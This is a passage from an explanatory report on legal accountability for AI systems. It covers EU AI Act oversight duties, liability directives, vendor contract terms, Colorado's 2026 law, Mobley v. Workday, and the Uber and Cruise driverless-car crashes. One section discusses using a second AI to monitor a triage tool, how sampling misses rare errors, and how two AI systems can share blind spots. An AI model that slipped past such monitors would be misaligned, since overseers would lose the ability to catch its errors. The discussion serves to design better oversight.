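The vendor might offer to supply the reviewers. They would know the tool well, but every correction they made would be evidence that their employer's product was wrong. Articles 14 and 26 do not require an overseer to be independent of the provider. Given how the Gujarat auditors behaved when the factories paid them, the hospital should choose the reviewers, pay them the same however often they overrule the tool, and have its own doctors recheck a sample of their decisions.

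### A second AI as the watcher

The hospital could use another AI system to monitor the triage tool, because the Act requires a deployer to "monitor" the system and the article does not specify who or what must do it. But the deployer must assign human oversight to natural persons, meaning human beings, so an AI system cannot hold that role, however accurate it is.

It can still help the people who do. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) pointed out, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, that human oversight has serious weaknesses. People react slowly, and an AI system can produce more results than anyone can check. Checking a sample will often miss rare errors. In the earlier example, the tool makes three serious errors among 3,000 patients a month. A nurse who reviewed a random 5% of cases would come across one about every seven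 months.

A second AI could read all 3,000 cases and send the most doubtful ones to the nurse. The Act leaves open whether this is enough. If the second AI sends 60 cases, the nurse sees only 2% of the triage tool's work. A regulator could reasonably accept that if the nurse could also open any other case, knew how often the second AI missed errors, and could stop the triage tool. It would be harder to accept if the nurse saw only the cases the second AI selected and couldn't check the selection. The hospital could test the selection by also sending the nurse some random cases.

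Two AI systems may also miss the same mistakes, especially if vendors built them on the same model. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop from a vending machine. The first version lost money. A later version, with better models and oversight tools that included a second AI acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. Because Anthropic had changed several things at once, the experiment does not show that the second AI caused the improvement. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation, so having one AI supervise another did not prevent obvious mistakes in a new setting.

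The second AI may need human oversight of its own. Under the amended Act, a component meant to prevent risks to health counts as a safety component. If the triage tool is a medical device that needs outside approval, software that catches its errors could therefore be high-risk too.

### Duties without information

The hospital has to monitor a system that others built and can change. Reed and colleagues object to such duties, citing the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only when the same firm has both the knowledge and the control. Critics could say that the Act separates the two.

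Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires providers to share what they know. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, its known limits, the oversight measures it needs and how to read its logs. The system must record events automatically. The written agreement under Article 25 should give the vendor information from the model developer, which the vendor can include in the instructions.

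For the triage tool, this is a fairly good reply. The tool does one job and outputs one of five urgency levels. The vendor can measure its accuracy before selling it, and the hospital can later compare its recommendations with patient outcomes. The main weakness is that the hospital gets the developer's information through the vendor. If the developer leaves something out, the hospital has no right under Article 25 to ask for it.

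The reply is much weaker for AI agents, which act for long periods with little supervision. Suppose the hospital replaces the triage tool with an agent whose goal is to shorten waiting times, and which can book beds, order blood tests and message doctors. Reed and colleagues explain that the user chooses the goal, while the agent chooses the means and may change them as it learns more. The agent can also recruit other AI systems to help. The vendor's instructions cannot describe every plan the agent might make.

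Gardhouse and colleagues examined how the Act applies to agents and found problems at several points in the chain. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system safely, but an automatic stop works only if somebody has predicted what should trigger it. People also cannot always restore an earlier state after an agent has acted. A nurse could cancel a bed booking, for example, but could not undo a dose of medicine.

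The model developer also cannot predict every risk, because some arise only when a vendor connects the model to particular tools. The vendor needs detailed information about the model to design good oversight, but Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's disclosure rules for developers are too general to provide it. The firms that supply an agent's tools, such as the hospital's booking software, often have no regulated role, and the Act relies mainly on their contracts with the vendor. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that voluntary template terms for these contracts will produce enough cooperation.

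This is a legal analysis, not a test of how firms behave under the Act, which is impossible until the high-risk rules apply. It also gives little weight to deployers' control over which systems an agent may use. The hospital cannot see inside the agent, but it could let the agent suggest blood tests but not order them, or book beds in only one ward. Those limits would make the agent less useful, but the hospital could set them without knowing how the developer trained the model.

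Regulators may not be able to fill the remaining gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff across all its units in late 2025, and paid them much less than AI companies or the UK's AI Security Institute did. They suggest pooling the information firms already report under the Act, so that somebody can see problems no single firm would notice.

### The new timetable

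The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to meet them were late. The Commission proposed applying the rules once the standards were ready. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected that idea and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their listed purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. A triage tool that is also a medical device falls into both categories. The amendment specifies which approval procedure the tool's vendor must follow but not which date applies, so a careful vendor would prepare for the earlier date.

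Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect before the new dates, even though they are in a different chapter from the rules that lawmakers postponed. They cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet.

Older systems get a further exemption, which covers both providers and deployers. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one unit of a design before the relevant date, it can keep selling that design without meeting the new rules until it makes a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, and this deadline may apply to some public hospitals.

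A vendor could therefore sell a 2027 triage tool in 2029 with no monitoring plan under Article 72, to a hospital with no oversight duty under Article 26. The vendor would also have a reason to avoid major improvements. It is unresolved whether a new model from the developer would count as a significant change in the tool's design. If it does, the exemption may not last long for products built on language models, which developers replace often.

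### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives injured people no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. They must seek compensation under other laws, notably the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after that date. The AI Act's first high-risk rules apply almost a year later.

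The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, whereas English law leaves doubt about whether software supplied on its own counts as one. The patient must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence such as logs, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses.

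A patient harmed by the triage tool could sue the vendor, and also the model developer if its model was a defective component. Each may be liable for the full amount, though the patient can collect it only once. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its own later updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This gives the vendor a financial reason to keep monitoring the tool after selling it.

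The hospital is not normally liable under the directive, because it did not make the product. It could become liable by substantially modifying the tool. The patient may still have a claim against the hospital under national law for careless treatment.

No contract can exclude or limit what these firms owe the patient under the directive. The firm that pays can still seek recourse under national law from others liable for the same harm, as a carrier can under the Hague Rules.

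A liability cap in the supply contract may reduce what the vendor recovers from the developer, as it may for an English hospital. The directive also expressly lets a company that uses a small software firm's component agree not to seek recourse from that firm at all. Lawmakers wanted to protect small suppliers, but such an agreement could lead to less care being taken over safety if the supplier is the only firm able to fix the component.

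### Joint liability that contracts cannot push downstream

In 2023, Kretschmer and colleagues went further and proposed replacing the Act's complicated rules for high-risk systems with a simpler duty. Developers and deployers of continually updated AI would be jointly responsible for correcting unlawful results quickly. Developers could not pass this duty to deployers or users by contract, and could escape liability only by disclosing enough about the system's inputs, such as its data.

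The proposal divides responsibility according to how often the system changes and where the problem with its data comes from.

| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System continually updated |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events, such as a change in the world the data describes | Developer | Developer |
| People's behaviour, such as an attempt to trick the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

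Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads licence plates at a car park. If the country introduces a new plate design, the developer should update the software. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. A chatbot that learns from its users falls into the other category. If people feed it biased data, both the developer of the model and the company offering the chatbot should be responsible, because each can do something to prevent it.

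The best argument for the proposal is that the firm closest to the user often cannot repair the system, while the developer that can repair it may not know anything is wrong. If both are responsible until the error is fixed, each has a reason to agree in advance how to share information and make repairs.

Kretschmer and colleagues recognised that heavy liability for developers could favour large companies, which can bear the risk more easily, and steer developers away from uncertain new uses. The table can also be hard to apply. The chest-pain error came partly from the hospital's shorter form. It resulted from how people used the system, rather than from an outside event or an attempt to trick anyone, so joint liability seems the closest fit.

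The 2023 proposal's bar on passing the duty downstream would also restrict contracts more than the Product Liability Directive does. Under the directive, a developer that has compensated a patient can still seek the money back from the hospital through an indemnity, if national law allows it. An indemnity that made the hospital pay for the developer's failure to correct its model would be hard to defend under the proposal.

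## Colorado's 2026 law and the terms of AI vendor contracts

The EU's AI Act leaves many details to contracts between vendors and customers. In most of the United States, contracts settle even more, because no general law divides AI safety duties among the firms in the chain. Small customers usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 sets of terms and policies from nine providers of AI coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted the clauses by subject: who owns the code, who is responsible if it is wrong, what the provider may do with customer data, and how the terms treat automated use. They discussed unclear clauses until they agreed.

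The providers generally give customers the rights to the tool's output and make them responsible for checking it. Their terms differ more on who pays when something goes wrong.

| Provider | What its terms provide |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (consumer terms) | Customers use the service "solely at your own risk", and Anthropic's total liability is at most $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater |
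| Replit | The customer covers any loss Replit suffers because of the customer's use |
| JetBrains | The customer covers claims about what it put into the tool and what came out |
| Cursor | The customer covers claims arising from unauthorised use, broken laws or content it submitted |
| OpenAI (business customers) | OpenAI covers some claims about the tool's output, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features |

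Replit's clause is the broadest because its wording does not require the customer to have done anything wrong. If Replit's AI damaged the records of a customer's client and the client sued Replit, the customer might have to pay for Replit's mistake.

OpenAI's promise instead protects the customer, but only if the customer has not switched off a filter. It resembles an indemnity that a vendor offers only to deployers that monitor properly, but OpenAI's condition is easier to enforce because OpenAI can probably tell from its own servers whether a customer switched off a filter.

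A liability cap can shift costs to the customer even without an indemnity. Suppose a freelance programmer has paid Anthropic $60 under its consumer terms, and Claude makes a change that costs the programmer $50,000. The programmer could recover at most $100 under the contract. Anthropic would still have its reputation to protect, but the contract would give it almost no financial reason to prevent the loss.

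These are public terms for coding tools. A large bank or hospital would usually negotiate its own, so the public terms are better evidence of what a small clinic would have to accept. Treude thinks they make sense when a person reads each suggestion before using it, but fit poorly when an agent makes a long series of changes by itself. Under the terms, whatever the agent does counts as the customer's own use.

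### Records that somebody else holds

A customer whose contract requires it to check an AI system's work may be unable to do so without records of what the system did. Treude recommends tools that record the prompts, the agent's actions and the model version.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, explain how this problem arises. AI agents make it cheap to combine services from several companies, so work moves easily between firms. The customer often remains responsible for a decision, but another company may hold the evidence needed to defend it.

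Suppose a lender in Denver uses a vendor's AI system to score applications for home loans. The lender rejects an applicant in March, and she complains in September. The lender has her application and its decision. The vendor has the record of which model scored her and which facts lowered her score, and it has replaced the model twice since March. If the contract didn't require the vendor to keep and share that record, the lender may be unable to explain why it rejected her.

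Some of the missing records are the customer's own fault. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for decision rules that staff write into an AI agent's instructions, outside the company's normal systems. For example, an employee at a lender might tell the agent to treat gaps in employment as a warning sign, and nobody would test the rule, record when it changed or check it against the lender's policy. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how common this is.

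Developers can know equally little about how their models are used further down the chain. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a military strike in Iran. A developer in that position cannot investigate a failure unless the customer shares its records.

### What Colorado requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* makes some of this sharing compulsory. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

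The 2026 Act replaces a 2024 law that imposed more duties on deployers. The 2024 law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess the impact of each high-risk system, review each system every year and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of finding any discrimination. The 2026 Act contains none of these duties. It largely replaces monitoring and incident reporting with duties to share information and keep records.

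The Act's "developer" includes any firm that sells or licenses a covered system, so the lender's vendor counts as one. It must give the lender:

- a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses
- a description of the kinds of data used to train it, as far as the vendor knows
- its known limitations and the circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having people review its decisions
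- the information the lender needs to explain decisions to applicants.

The vendor may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the lender if it withholds information that the lender needs for its explanations. That notice does not supply the missing information, but it gives the lender a reason to ask for more or choose another vendor.

The vendor must also report any update that it knows, or should know, is likely to affect the system's results in a way that matters for its intended use. A hospital using the triage tool would have wanted this notice before the chest-pain error. But the vendor only has to give notice "within a reasonable time", which could mean after the update. If the vendor changed the scoring on 1 June and told the lender on 20 June, the lender would already have made almost three weeks of decisions with a version it had not tested.

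The company that trained the underlying model may have no legal duty to the lender. The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be part of such a system, and it is exempt if it did not actually know about that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of software firms will often be able to say it didn't know. The vendor would then have to find out for itself whether a model update had changed its scores.

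For at least three years, both the vendor and the lender must keep the records they need to prove compliance. The Act's examples of these records include version numbers and lists of changes. The Act does not give the lender a right to the vendor's logs of individual decisions, so the lender would still have to negotiate for the record of the March application.

The Act requires the vendor to supply monitoring instructions but does not expressly require the lender to follow them. The EU's AI Act does require deployers to monitor high-risk systems according to the provider's instructions.

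Only the attorney general can enforce these information and record-keeping duties. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), until 2030 a firm generally gets 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before the attorney general can act. This correction period works well for a missing document, which the vendor can send late, but badly for a late warning, because by then the lender has already made the decisions.

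Most of the Act would not help a Colorado hospital that bought the triage tool. Organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from the duties on information, records and review, except in employment decisions. Medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees are also exempt.

### Human review after a refusal

When the lender's system contributes to a refusal, the lender must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong information and to have a person reconsider the decision.

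The Act defines "meaningful human review" more precisely than the EU defines human oversight. The lender must designate a trained reviewer with authority to approve, change or overturn the decision. The reviewer must look at the relevant available evidence, such as the applicant's payslips, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind the result.

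The Act requires the reviewer to be an individual, so an AI system cannot fill the role. The definition does not require an employee, so the lender could use somebody from an outside agency. It could even designate somebody from the vendor, because the Act, like the EU's, does not require the reviewer to be independent. That would create the same conflict of interest as letting a vendor supply a hospital's overseers.

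This review is closer to an appeal than to continuous oversight. It happens only if an applicant asks for it after an adverse decision, and the lender has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An applicant who doesn't suspect an error may never ask. A reviewer who sees one rejected applicant at a time might also correct several mistakes without noticing that the system was rejecting too many people from one group.

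The attorney general must issue rules on these reviews by 1 January 2027. The rules could specify what counts as commercially reasonable, and perhaps how a lender can show that its reviewer did not simply accept the score.

### Dividing the blame

The Act does not give rejected applicants a new right to sue. But if an applicant sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, both the vendor and the lender may be liable, and the court must divide fault between them according to how much each contributed.

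Suppose the lender's system gives applicants of one race unfairly low scores. The vendor knew that its training data might cause this and did not tell the lender. The lender's own monthly figures showed the gap, but nobody looked at them. A court awards the applicants $1 million, assigning 60% of the fault to the vendor and 40% to the lender. The vendor owes $600,000 and the lender $400,000.

The vendor is liable only if the lender used the system in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. If the vendor sold the system for car loans and the lender used it to select employees, the vendor would not be liable under this part of the Act.

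Dividing liability this way protects each firm from paying for the other's mistakes, but applicants lose money if one firm cannot pay. The Act does not make each firm liable for the whole sum, although other law may. If the vendor is bankrupt and no other law helps, the applicants collect $400,000 of their $1 million. Under a non-delegable duty like the one in *Woodland*, the firm that hired the vendor would have to pay the full $1 million.

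Courts may also find it hard to decide what "fault" means. US discrimination law often prohibits a practice that disproportionately harms one group without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. Proving this kind of discrimination, called disparate impact, does not require proof of carelessness. If neither firm was careless, the Act has no formula for dividing the damages.

### The clause on indemnities

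The lender and the vendor might try to undo the court's division by contract. Section 6-1-1707(7) of the Act limits their ability to do so. A contract term is "contrary to public policy and void" if it "purports to indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a firm against discrimination damages "resulting from the developer's or deployer's own acts or omissions".

Even if the vendor has promised to cover "all claims" arising from the lender's use of the system, the lender cannot pass on its $400,000 share, because it incurred that share by ignoring its own monthly figures. The lender therefore keeps a financial reason to read the figures, which the earlier indemnity arithmetic suggests it might lose if the vendor covered everything. That incentive matters more because the Act contains no separate duty to monitor.

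The rest of the promise is much less exposed.

| Claim against the lender | Does the clause void the vendor's promise to cover it? |
|---|---|
| Discrimination under Colorado law, because of the lender's own acts or omissions | Yes |
| Discrimination under Colorado law, because of the vendor's acts | Probably not |
| Discrimination under federal lending law | No |
| A careless error that affects applicants of every group equally | No |
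| A data breach or a copyright claim | No |
| A penalty for failing to send an applicant the required notice | No, though another law might |

The clause's largest gap is that it covers only damages under state law, although one credit refusal can violate both Colorado's discrimination laws and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If a rejected applicant sued only under the federal act, the vendor's promise could remain in force.

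The entry for the vendor's own acts is uncertain because the clause refers to "the developer's or deployer's own" acts without saying that they must be those of the firm receiving the indemnity. A literal reading could void a vendor's promise to pay for its own mistakes. That reading makes little sense, since the clause seems meant to make each firm pay for what it did wrong. The ambiguity may rarely matter, because the court should already have assigned the vendor's share to the vendor.

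A court could also strike out the whole promise instead of only the part about discrimination. Courts have done this to some overly broad construction clauses under New York's anti-indemnity statute. Colorado's Act otherwise leaves business contracts enforceable, which supports keeping the valid part. A careful lender would still limit the promise to what the law permits and put different kinds of claims in separate clauses.

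Under the same clause, a lender's promise to cover the vendor's discrimination damages also fails where the vendor's own acts caused them. The one exception is when the vendor gave the lender all the required information and the lender then used the system for a purpose the vendor never intended.

Either firm can still buy insurance for its own share, with the same effect on incentives as under the Scaffold Law.

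The clause covers far fewer failures than New York's rule for construction. If the triage tool makes the same mistake with everyone, a patient it sends to the wrong queue has no discrimination claim, so the vendor could still require the hospital to indemnify it for the mistake. The American Medical Association's objection to such indemnities would still apply.

### The AI LEAD Act

The proposed federal *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would cover more kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and severe distress. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. Developers would be liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they had taken all possible care.

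The bill restricts liability limits, which Colorado's clause does not mention. A developer could not use a contract with a deployer to waive rights, forbid a particular court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit its liability for harm from its product. The same ban would apply to developers' and deployers' standard terms for users. A court could not enforce a term that broke the rule.

The $100 liability cap in Anthropic's consumer terms would be hard to defend if a defect had caused a serious injury. A $5 million cap that a large bank had negotiated in return for a lower price might be reasonable. The bill does not define "reasonable", so courts would have to decide which caps qualify.

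Colorado's clause voids some promises to pay for another firm's discrimination damages, but it does not expressly restrict caps on liability, as the bill does. The bill does not expressly prohibit indemnities, so a vendor might respond to it by accepting full liability to injured people and requiring its customers to reimburse it. A court could treat that requirement as, in effect, an unreasonable limit on liability, but the wording is open to dispute.

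Under the bill, if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's reach or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed and can then seek reimbursement from the developer. In the lending example, if the bill covered the applicants' losses, the lender could owe the vendor's $600,000 and have only a claim against a bankrupt company to recover it. The lender would therefore have a strong reason to check the vendor's finances and insurance before buying.

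Under the bill, the court must dismiss the deployer from a case when the developer is already a party and can pay, unless the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A deployer that carelessly ignores the monthly figures has done neither, so the bill would give a lender with a wealthy vendor little reason to monitor the system. Other laws would have to provide that reason. A safer version of the bill would also hold the deployer liable for failures in the work that only the deployer can do.

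The bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025. As of June 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Mobley v. Workday

A court in California is already considering whether people can sue an AI vendor over work that its customers delegated to it. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform starting in 2017 and got none of them. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

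Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was only a software vendor.

Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's main claims against Workday to continue in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, so Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. The judge did not decide whether the tools discriminated, because at this stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

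The agency theory gives an applicant another firm to sue, but the employer remains liable too. Judge Lin wrote that employers "cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating their traditional functions."

To show why a second defendant can be necessary, she gave the example of a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who have no idea it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the discrimination to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. In this example, the agency theory makes the firm that knows about the discrimination liable, which partly answers Reed and colleagues' concern about blaming firms for things they cannot see.

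Workday's best precedent was a 1993 appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these statutes. The court had reasoned that an employer facing liability would quickly correct its own supervisors. Judge Lin thought this reasoning did not apply to Workday, because Mobley had not alleged that Workday's customers had tight control over the company or its tools. Holding a customer liable might therefore do little to make Workday change its tools.

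Not every software company would be an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others, according to Mobley. This distinction resembles the earlier one between a thermometer and the triage tool.

The judge dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. She let the disparate impact claims proceed.

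### The case since 2024

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a group case, so that other applicants could learn about it and join. Three more applicants later joined Mobley as named plaintiffs. The court issued another order on 6 March 2026. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing says that order changed very little.

A ruling on 22 June 2026 went further. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Judge Lin let claims under California's own discrimination law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability under that law depended on its customers' liability. The judge held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the work, so an applicant need not first prove a case against every employer that rejected them.

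The applicants have had less success getting evidence. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a judge ruled around the start of June that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it. A vendor that runs its tests through its lawyers may therefore be able to withhold the results from the people its product affects.

Colorado's Act might not change this, because it does not require a vendor to disclose legally protected information. The vendor would still have to describe the system's known limitations, so it should not be able to use privilege to hide a known bias from the lender entirely. But a customer that received only a short description could not check how well the vendor had tested the system.

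Law360 reported that in July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims about age. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, covered the applicants' attempt in September to turn the case into a class action.

Workday opposed that attempt on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that the proposed classes would include millions of people who had applied to hundreds of employers over six years. It also asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

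Workday's main argument is that it "made none of the decisions", because employers choose whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to examine each job separately to learn whether the employer had handed the decision to Workday. The argument is reasonable for an employer whose recruiters read every application, but much weaker for one that rejected people automatically.

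Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age group. Applicants normally can't know whether it scored them. Workday and its customers hold the records where any proof would be, so the outcome may depend on what those records contain and whether the applicants can obtain them.

Workday points out that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software did no harm, because most applications for most jobs end that way. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at both kinds of employer. Workday says that the data the applicants obtained from it contains no ages, and that their expert did not analyse age.

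An employer trying to check the software for age bias would face the same obstacle unless someone had recorded or estimated applicants' ages. On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin is due to hear Workday's two requests and the applicants' case for a class action.

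## Driverless cars: hired overseers and the reporting of crashes

The job applicants suing Workday may never see the records that would show how its software treated them. Driverless car crashes leave better evidence, because the cars log what their sensors detect and cameras often film the people inside. Investigators have reconstructed two American crashes in enough detail to show how human oversight and incident response failed.

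### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a second-by-second account based on the car's data.

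| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar first detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
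| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

The system predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

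Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her that the pause had begun. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not if it could only make the impact less severe.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements with its own braking active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

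### Supervising the supervisor

Uber was therefore relying on Vasquez, and she was not watching the road. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports a different account from her lawyers, who said she was reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

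The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that Uber's poor supervision of operators had contributed. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators this way breaking the company's phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

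Uber should have seen from those 18 violations that the problem went beyond one person. People who monitor an automated system tend to pay less attention as they come to trust it, which researchers call automation complacency. It gets worse as the system improves, because failures become rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which removed the only person who could have noticed at the time that she was looking down.

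### The legal outcome and the "moral crumple zone"

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), so no court decided how much of the blame belonged to the company. The local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber, so a prosecutor from another county, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

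Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Billeaud, her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber paid compensation, but Vasquez was the only one convicted of a crime.

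The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern before the case was over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had only limited power to prevent.

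One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early headlines blamed human error, and operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The plant's designers and managers had made the operators' mistakes much more likely.

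Elish does not claim that this happens in every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the public heard about the accidents. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief suggested within days that Uber would probably not be at fault.

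Vasquez is a harder case for Elish's argument than the operators at Three Mile Island. Elish wrote before the NTSB published its full findings. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had the information and the controls, so holding her responsible for not looking is reasonable. But she did not decide to disable the Volvo's brakes, remove the second operator or leave the recordings unwatched. Elish's argument is a good reason to investigate those decisions as thoroughly as the operator's conduct, even when the operator was plainly at fault.

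The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Given the NTSB's estimate, she did not need to respond instantly. She also had to stay alert through whole shifts in which the car nearly always drove itself correctly, which was harder.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, was driving in San Francisco with no operator inside. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her and stopped, but its sensors did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

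Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state commission. Several people outside the company's headquarters had seen signs of the dragging that night. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two or three car lengths behind the car and photographed the trail. Somebody told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures on the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the injured woman's privacy.

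The company's remote assistance staff, who receive the first report of a crash, were in Arizona. Notes from an internal interview record that one of them saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise's mass redundancies, and neither gave the firm an interview. Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation never settled exactly what the remote team saw.

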